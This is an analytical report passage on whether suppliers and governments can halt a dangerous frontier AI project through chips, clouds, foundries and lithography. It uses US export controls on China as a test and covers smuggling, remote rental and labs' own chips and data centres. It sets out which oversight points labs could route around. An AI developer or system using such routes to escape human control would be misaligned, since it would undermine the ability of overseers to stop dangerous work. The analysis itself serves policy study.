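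American states have some power of their own, mainly over new data centres. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing approvals for them, according to IT之家. A pause would not affect the chips already running at OpenAI's Texas site, but it could slow every lab that planned to expand in the state. It would also help companies that already own data centres, which is why Palihapitiya thought it would let SpaceX raise its prices.

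The harder case is a dangerous project that Washington supports. Neither the labs nor the clouds could then easily refuse, and the remaining correction points would be abroad, in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan's government could in principle stop TSMC from supplying new chips for all five labs. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and political support against China, so it would be very reluctant to do this to American companies. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence, and a Dutch refusal would take years to have much effect. So these governments probably add fewer independent decisions than the table suggests.

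### Power used for other ends

Suppliers that can stop a dangerous lab can also stop a careful one. The dispute with the Pentagon was partly about limits that Anthropic considered necessary for safety, and Hegseth's proposed boycott would have punished the company for keeping them. If the cloud providers had complied, other labs would have learned that they could lose access to computing power for refusing a dangerous use. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage the people who understand the technology best from openly debating catastrophic misuse.

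Concentrated supply makes this kind of pressure easier, because a government that wants to silence a critic needs to threaten only a few companies, and they may give in to threats it could never defend in court. Even if nobody misuses upstream correction points, relying on them gives labs that fear losing their supply a reason to stay on good terms with the government of the day. Suppliers could also misuse their position. SpaceX, for example, could use its exit from the Anthropic contract to raise prices or weaken a competitor, and call the decision a safety measure.

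Courts provide some protection, but they take time. Lin suspended the boycott 27 days after Hegseth announced it. If the cloud providers had complied at once, Anthropic could have spent nearly four weeks without most of its computers. Courts could also interrupt a justified shutdown, because a lab that persuaded a judge to suspend the order could resume training while the case continued.

American law allows the government to act first and hold a hearing later in a real emergency. Lin gives the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, because the group might move it if warned. A lab that could copy a dangerous model out of its data centre seems a similar case. But the government would have to explain why acting against that particular project couldn't wait for a hearing. When it punished Anthropic, its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials completed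 only after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment.

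## Test the claim on the export controls against China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back China's AI developers by controlling what suppliers can sell them. This is the largest attempt so far to influence AI development through its suppliers. It is a demanding test of the claim because the Chinese government helps its developers find other suppliers.

### How Washington reaches foreign suppliers

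The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires exporters to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips, or the tools for making them, to China. If BIS refuses the licence, the supplier can't fill the order.

Most AI chips come from factories outside the United States. BIS covers them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. The leading foundries all use American tools, so the rule can cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

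BIS used a version of this rule in May 2020 against Huawei, which now designs China's leading AI chips. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries that September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. A foreign government's rule was therefore enough to make TSMC stop supplying a major customer within four months.

Controlling chipmaking tools takes more governments, because the Netherlands and Japan also produce advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates the current campaign to 2018, when Washington began pressing the Dutch to keep ASML's EUV machines from the Chinese foundry SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first in 2019. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on other advanced tools in 2023. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements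 to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended American control to more foreign-made tools.

### The rules in December 2026

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside the limits. After October 2022 it sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. BIS tightened the limits from 16 November 2023, as the National Law Review describes, and Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, which had fast memory but only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that July. By then China had its own reasons to discourage use of the chip, and it restricted imports.

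In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS began reviewing licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to Chinese customers.

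Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. But Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it was no longer shipping them. So a Chinese company can't get an H200 from Nvidia, even though American policy has allowed some sales. It also still can't legally buy a Blackwell chip.

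A new rule that took effect two days later requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

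### How much computing China has

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by country instead of owner, and reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

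Smuggling explains much of the gap between the two Chinese figures. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, and another 660,000 through smuggling. The total of roughly 1.9 million is about 9% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide.

How many chips China would have had without the controls is harder to estimate. In November 2023, Nvidia's finance chief said that China and the other restricted countries had recently provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept a 20% share of the world's chips, they would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, twice what they got. But their share might have fallen anyway, because American spending grew so quickly. A reasonable guess is therefore that the controls reduced China's chip supply by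 up to half.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets a larger total by including Western clouds. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen that number estimated how much computing China's AI services need, and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk admits that the second method involved a lot of guesswork and that both analysts could be wrong.

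### Prices, shortages and idle chips

The chips Nvidia designed to satisfy the controls gave Chinese buyers little computing power for their money. Those buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. Buyers elsewhere pay about $17,000 per H100-equivalent for a B300. This comparison understates the H20's value, because its fast memory made it better at running models than its peak speed suggests, but Chinese labs clearly paid a lot more for training.

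Smugglers also typically charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for banned chips. In November 2026, the black-market price of a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone. An executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that the shortage could slow the adoption of AI.

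Yet media reports cited by AI Frontiers suggest that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused. State-owned companies had built many data centres and run them badly, so the national chip total overstates how many chips the best developers can use. The controls also affected the quality of Chinese models much less than they affected the number of chips, since models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have come close to the best American models.

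### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It combines two methods and puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One method starts from indictments and news reports, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted to China. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the true fraction could plausibly be from 10% to 80%. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

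The other method looks at sellers in China:

chips smuggled = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through visible sellers

For example, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips a year. If 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, the total smuggled would be about 146,000 a year. Epoch AI uses a range of values for each number and estimates about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

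Earlier studies estimated somewhat less smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, which would be roughly a tenth of the computing power China acquired for training that year (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI based its model of sellers on the earlier work, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

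Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds a larger mismatch earlier in the route. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. Some of these servers are ordinary and legal, but those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

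Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips provide as much computing per watt as OpenAI's 2025 fleet, they equal about 1.4 million H100s. This estimate is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but it includes chips that arrived in 2026 and relies partly on private data.

If the central estimate is right, smugglers moved more computing power than the 250,000 H100-equivalents used for the GPT-6 Astra run. But they delivered it to many buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 chips at a time, so perhaps no single developer had enough for such a run.

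Enforcement has mostly come too late to prevent delivery. On 1 October 2026, American police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged $300 million of shipments through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and a similar case from 2025, investigators used shipping and payment records to trace the route months or years after the shipments, according to *5G CATS* (2026). Barnett warns that chips without formal records may also go undetected under any later agreement to restrain AI.

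### Renting chips they cannot buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent a banned chip legally in another country. BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing this practice after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A White House official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips through a company in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether the agency could regulate cloud services.

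Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Chinese companies could have rented at most that many, and other customers were already using much of that capacity.

The November rule avoids the legal doubt by regulating the chips instead of the service. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 0.3% of the computing in the Astra run. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or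 they "face future export restrictions".

This kind of conditional sale could make upstream control more precise, and cloud providers and their suppliers have reacted quickly. Downing reports that Nvidia had already set its overseas partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. By early December, Nanos and colleagues write, Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators there were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold.

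One remaining gap is that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. An export rule works poorly in this case because the chips never leave the country.

### Stockpiles and a shell company

Huawei began getting chips from TSMC again after 2020, although TSMC had refused it as a customer. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company ordered more than 2 million processors for Huawei until 2024. TSMC made them without recognising them as Huawei's. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found a TSMC processor and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

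BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. These checks still fail if TSMC accepts a false name.

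Huawei also bought a large stock of memory before BIS restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign processors and memory in 2026. If so, the stockpiles delayed the full effect of the refusal by about two years.

### China's own chips

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, most of them far more powerful. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

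Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the peak speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. But even a very large Chinese site is small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

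Part of the problem is manufacturing. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, exposing the same layer several times. This is slower, and each extra step adds a chance of error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips.

Defects make large processors especially expensive. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working chips is

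yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of one chip. With an invented defect rate of 0.3, a 6.65 cm² processor would work only 14% of the time, but a 4 cm² one would work 30% of the time. Huawei made almost exactly this change in size between the 910C and the 950, probably because it now relies more on SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes SMIC's yields as poor, and says Huawei will also operate factories of its own.

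High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only now increasing production. Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, half use slower memory, about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had assembled a prototype in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China would then need to turn the prototype into machines that run reliably in a factory.

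### Forecasts that disagree

Most of the disagreement about China's future output is about whether its fast-growing chip industry can keep growing without foreign parts. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analysis firm Futurum, predicts that China's AI chips will stop depending on foreign suppliers around 2027–2028. It reports that Huawei's revenue from AI chips grew almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

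The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that Huawei will make only 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, according to Feith's article for the Hudson Institute. That is about 155,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

| Forecast | Huawei's or China's position | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | Under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Huawei uses up its foreign stockpile |
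| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only | About 1% through 2028 | Nvidia's output also keeps growing |
| Epoch AI, heavy smuggling | About 11% in 2028 | Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as China makes for it |
| IFP | 1–2% of American output in 2026 | Tool controls prevent production at scale |
| Futurum | Free of foreign suppliers around 2027–2028 | Chinese memory catches up by 2028 and production grows without EUV |

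Epoch AI's case is more convincing for the next two years. Huawei achieved much of the revenue growth that Futurum describes while using processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and it can't count on either again. Revenue also doesn't measure how much computing customers get. But Epoch AI's case could weaken quickly if China's memory industry improves, and Epoch AI itself expects memory to become less of a bottleneck by 2028.

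In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, rejects the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China was only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The output figures support McGuire, and Huang had a commercial interest in persuading Washington that the controls were pointless.

### Do the controls hasten their own failure?

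In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model how a dominant country gains power by threatening to cut off trade. The threat works because the alternatives are poor. Other countries anticipate it, so they give up some of the gains from trade to make themselves less dependent. A simplified version is that a country should build its own supply if

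p × L > S

where p is the chance that a foreign supplier cuts it off, L is what it would lose and S is the extra cost of supplying itself. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a cut-off would cost China $100 billion a year and self-sufficiency costs $20 billion. If the chance of a cut-off is 5%, relying on imports is cheaper. If sanctions raise it to 50%, self-sufficiency is clearly worth the money. Once China has its own industry, L falls and the next threat has less effect.

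Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls are helping those competitors. Subsidies could help Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, make chips, but they couldn't provide a large market without Nvidia, as the controls do. Sales in that market pay for research, and developers who write software for Huawei's chips become less tied to Nvidia's.

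The opposing view is that Huawei already has more demand than it can make chips for. IFP also expects China to create demand for its own chips whatever the United States does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. China restricted the H20 after the United States allowed its sale again, which supports this. IFP therefore recommends tightening the controls on chipmaking tools, including a ban on the DUV machines that SMIC uses to make AI chips.

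Both sides may be right about different parts of the controls. Banning finished chips gives China more reason to build its own, while banning chipmaking tools makes that harder. For now, production capacity limits Huawei's output more than demand does, so selling China more Nvidia chips would mostly add to its compute rather than displace Huawei's chips. That could change once Chinese factories can meet demand. The controls on tools would then have delayed China by several years, but the controls on chips would have helped create a competitor that can supply developers without American permission.

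### Gallium and China's own leverage

China can retaliate further upstream. It produces about 99% of the world's gallium, and this share alone gives an HHI of about 9,800. In August 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics. China banned exports of both to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after BIS released new controls, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

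Gallium is important for radar and power electronics, but AI processors are made of silicon, so the ban threatened other industries more than it threatened Nvidia. Akimitsu also argues that China dominates because of where companies built refineries, not because of geology. Gallium occurs in small amounts in aluminium ore, which many countries process. The theory of substitution therefore applies to China's leverage too, and when China uses that leverage, it encourages others to build refineries.

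China got more from threatening to restrict rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking tools. In October 2025 it announced that even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences, similar to the American rule on foreign goods. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the plan, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A government that uses its suppliers as correction points therefore has to consider which of its own suppliers the other government controls.

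### Slowing a rival and stopping a lab at home

The controls are good evidence that governments can use suppliers to limit how much computing power a rival has. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia all gave up valuable sales when the law required it. Few governments had to act where the supply chain is narrowest. The United States led on chips, and the Netherlands and Japan joined it on tools. But to keep restricted chips from reaching China through other countries, many resellers, cloud providers and customs officers have had to act. The smallest blocking set can therefore be one company for a new order but dozens for chips already sold.

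The export controls are much weaker evidence that suppliers can stop a dangerous project. They limit computing for all Chinese developers, whether careful or careless. BIS did not choose its targets by testing their models, and it did not make any developer agree to pause. The ban on EUV machines has had seven years to work, but a government worried about a particular training run might have only weeks.

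Unlike a Chinese lab, an American lab couldn't count on a powerful state to finance new suppliers or protect smugglers, so a refusal to supply it would be more effective. But it might already have more compute than all of China, and border controls can't stop chips that are already in the country. The US government can instead inspect the lab or take it to court, which it can't do to DeepSeek.

When the US government used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, it gave orders to the developer and not to its suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that Anthropic took its models offline for everyone because it couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

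Political will is the other large difference. Both American parties want to stay ahead of China, yet Washington banned sales of the H20 chip to China, allowed them again within three months, and then approved the stronger H200. It also shelved draft restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand before adopting new ones in November 2026. A government that hesitates this much over sales to a rival would probably find it even harder to cut off one of its own leading companies.

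## Allow for in-house chips and developers' own data centres

American companies are also trying to depend less on their suppliers, mainly to save money and avoid shortages. Cloud companies and labs design their own AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic are arranging data centres outside the usual clouds. Each project removes only some suppliers from the chain.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

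Google's lead in AI compute comes mostly from its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. They provided roughly three-quarters of its compute at the end of 2025, and Google uses them to train and run its Gemini models. If Nvidia refused to sell to Google, Google's fleet would grow more slowly, but DeepMind could keep training frontier models.

Google still needs Broadcom, which has agreed to develop and supply future TPUs through 2031, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. Like Nvidia, Google also depends on TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

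Google's power over its TPUs also depends on where they are. It can quickly disconnect a customer from TPUs in its own data centres, but other companies now own some TPUs themselves. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Google presumably can't switch those chips off and can only refuse to supply more, as Nvidia can with its own chips.

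Amazon's Trainium has not spread in this way. Amazon rents the chips out through its own cloud, so it can still disconnect users. Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium, and its ten-year contract with Amazon covers these chips and up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, as Augment reports. TSMC makes these chips too.

### Microsoft's and Meta's smaller programmes

Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. In August 2026, Shan, Xie and Nanos wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that neither company's chip programme had got off the ground, although both had been working on chips for much longer than OpenAI. Both would therefore have few chips of their own to use if Nvidia refused to supply them.

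In January 2026, Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, a chip mainly for running models. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, and it uses high-bandwidth memory. Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom and at first used them for recommender systems. The version it described in 2024 used ordinary memory rather than high-bandwidth memory. Ordinary memory is slower but avoids the tightest shortage. However, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron also make most of the world's ordinary memory.

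### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom turned it into a manufacturable chip and provided the networking, and Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks. The chip is for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. OpenAI planned to install the first chips by the end of 2026.

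TSMC makes the processor on its 3-nanometre process and joins it to the memory with its CoWoS packaging. Shan and colleagues say the memory probably comes from Samsung. In their tests, Jalapeño did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though OpenAI supplied the numbers and Shan and colleagues could check only some. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, because Jalapeño will reach data centres later than Rubin does.

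Jalapeño also gives some idea of how long a lab needs to develop an alternative to Nvidia's chips. OpenAI says that it took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the foundry. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to tape-out from the first hiring, in mid-2024, but they expect most of the output only in late 2027, about three and a half years after the project began. OpenAI's next target is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, or about 80,000 chips at 128 chips per 160-kilowatt system. That is less than 2% of the data-centre capacity that forecasters expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, OpenAI and Broadcom intend to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips, Tom's Hardware reported.

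TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* predicts that OpenAI will keep relying on Nvidia for training, but an inference chip can still indirectly weaken Nvidia's hold on training. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If Jalapeño took over that work, OpenAI could move the freed GPUs to research and double its research compute without buying more GPUs. Inference chips can also do part of reinforcement learning by generating the answers that the model learns from.

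Anthropic would gain less from this kind of chip. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Moving all of that work to new chips would increase its research compute by at most half.

Jalapeño doesn't remove cloud providers as a correction point either. Broadcom's chief executive said that Microsoft and other partners would host the chips, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft would probably buy 40% of them. Microsoft could still turn off the chips in its own data centres.

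### Anthropic's chip and Samsung

Anthropic's plans are less advanced. In August a spokesperson confirmed that the company would design a chip together with its future models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), which describes an inference chip as likely. Reuters, as relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic为什么都开始自己造芯片？* (2026), reported that Anthropic was considering chips for training as well. Anthropic had also thought about buying the chip start-up MatX for about $7 billion, but dropped the idea and discussed a partnership.

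The choice of foundry matters more here than the choice of design. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* first reported the talks between the two companies in July, citing three people with direct knowledge of the project. Anthropic had not committed to a design at that time, according to Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*. By October, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* described an initial order of around 200,000 chips on Samsung's 2-nanometre process, with Broadcom doing the design work. The order has been reported, but no contract has been announced.

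If the reported speed of 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second is right, each chip equals about two H100s. The order would then equal about 400,000 H100s, compared with an estimated 250,000 or more for the Astra run. So a trial order that is small by industry standards could be enough for a frontier run, if the chip can train models. The order would still be a small part of Anthropic's supply. Its chips would draw about 260 megawatts, while Broadcom's management indicated demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027, according to 22V Research (2026).

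Rumours of Anthropic's chip project first appeared in April 2026. If it takes as long as Jalapeño, Anthropic will not have the chip in large numbers until late 2029.

### Musk's chip factory

Elon Musk wants to go further and manufacture chips. Terafab, a planned factory complex, is meant to supply Tesla, SpaceX and SpaceX's AI lab, according to Yu (2026) in *Inside Terafab*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports an initial investment of $16.8 billion and 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, mentions a possible expansion to $119 billion and a target of test chips in 2027. For comparison, TSMC, which already knew how to make advanced chips, announced in 2025 that it would spend $165 billion in Arizona.

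A working Terafab would make SpaceX less dependent on TSMC and Samsung, but much more dependent on ASML. Unlike TSMC, a new factory owns no EUV machines, so ASML could stop it from ever making advanced chips by refusing to sell it any. TSMC may also remain involved, since HardverFokusz.hu carried a report in October that TSMC and Musk were planning a factory together.

### Which suppliers remain

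The table follows each chip up the supply chain. "HBM" is high-bandwidth memory.

| Chip | Designer | Design partner | Foundry | Memory | Lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM | ASML |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | TSMC | HBM | ASML |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | Not confirmed | TSMC | HBM | ASML |
| MTIA (2024 version) | Meta | Broadcom | TSMC | Ordinary memory | ASML |
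| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | TSMC | HBM, probably from Samsung | ASML |
| Anthropic's chip (reported plan) | Anthropic | Broadcom | Samsung | HBM, maker unknown | ASML |

Every existing in-house chip reduces the need for Nvidia but not for TSMC, the memory makers or ASML. The exceptions are plans for later in the decade.

Broadcom has gained the most from this change. It works on four of the six chips, so it could become a correction point that the usual lists miss. Blocking a lab at the design layer used to take refusals from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. If OpenAI could also train on its own chip, Jalapeño, those four refusals would no longer be enough to block it. But Broadcom could withhold both Jalapeño and Google's TPU, so refusals from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom would be enough. The number of refusals needed stays at four as long as Google and OpenAI both depend on Broadcom.

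An in-house chip also makes a lab easier to single out. TSMC could stop making OpenAI's Jalapeño without affecting its other customers, but it can't stop making Nvidia's standard chips for just one lab. OpenAI could go back to Nvidia, so losing Jalapeño would mostly delay it and raise its costs rather than stop it.

### What a move to Samsung or Intel would change

If Anthropic had a Samsung-made chip that could train frontier models, cutting off its supply of new chips would take two foundries, TSMC and Samsung, instead of TSMC alone. If the chip could only run models, TSMC alone could still cut off its supply of new training chips.

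Samsung makes memory as well as processors, so it could also supply almost everything else in the chip (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) adds that Samsung would use EUV machines and package the chip in South Korea with its own method. If Samsung supplied the memory too, neither TSMC nor SK Hynix would be involved, and one decision at Samsung could stop the chip.

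A move by Google would matter more, because it already orders TPUs in large volumes. TechSoda's *Anthropic Explores Custom 2nm AI Chip with Samsung* cites a report that Google is considering Samsung for part of its future production. Such rumours often come to nothing. The chip designer MediaTek denied a similar story about itself and said it was staying with TSMC. Saleem advised readers to be just as sceptical of the story about Anthropic. However, Samsung's contract with Tesla gives it at least one large customer for its newest process.

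Using Intel would change which governments have influence. Intel makes and packages chips in the United States, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in it in 2025. A lab could in theory combine Intel processors with Micron memory without needing the agreement of any Taiwanese or South Korean company. This matters most if the US government supports a dangerous project, because the only foreign correction points left would be ASML and ASML's suppliers. However, Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments would still have some influence.

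### Anthropic Direct

Labs are also trying to replace cloud providers. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips and puts them in data centres that partners build and run for it alone. Forlini reports that Anthropic is doing this because the big clouds are competitors, which might put their own needs first when compute is scarce and can learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

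Anthropic commits to data centre buildings before it chooses the chips. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Fluidstack develops and runs data centres for Anthropic, and that the first site began operating this year. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. It leases the chips from Broadcom for five years, but some contracts for power and buildings last 20.

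The lease payments for Anthropic Direct total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, or about $25 billion a year. That is roughly three-quarters of the yearly minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. The company buys very little of this outright. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. All its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, according to an amendment of 10 November cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

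Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds would join GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, to own a new company, Theseus Infrastructure. Theseus will build data centres, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic. Another partner, TeraWulf, began as a bitcoin miner. It has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, to be ready in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

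### OpenAI's own sites

OpenAI relies on other companies for its best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The data-centre developer Crusoe built it, and Oracle installs the chips and rents them to OpenAI, so Oracle could still disconnect OpenAI as any cloud provider could.

A second Texas site looks more like Anthropic Direct. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease 1.2 gigawatts in Milam County from SB Energy, a SoftBank company in which OpenAI also invested. SB Energy will build and operate the data centre. With the same computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the site could hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for four Astra-sized runs at once. Whether a cloud provider could stop those runs would depend on who controlled the chips.

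### When a cloud stops being a correction point

A cloud provider stops being a correction point for a project once the lab can run the whole project on machines the provider can't switch off, even if the lab remains a cloud customer. By the same measure of computing power per gigawatt, TeraWulf's Kentucky site alone could hold about 370,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic fills the site with chips it leases directly, it could still repeat the Astra run in 2028 even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refused to serve it. Their refusal would do more harm to Anthropic's service for customers and its other research.

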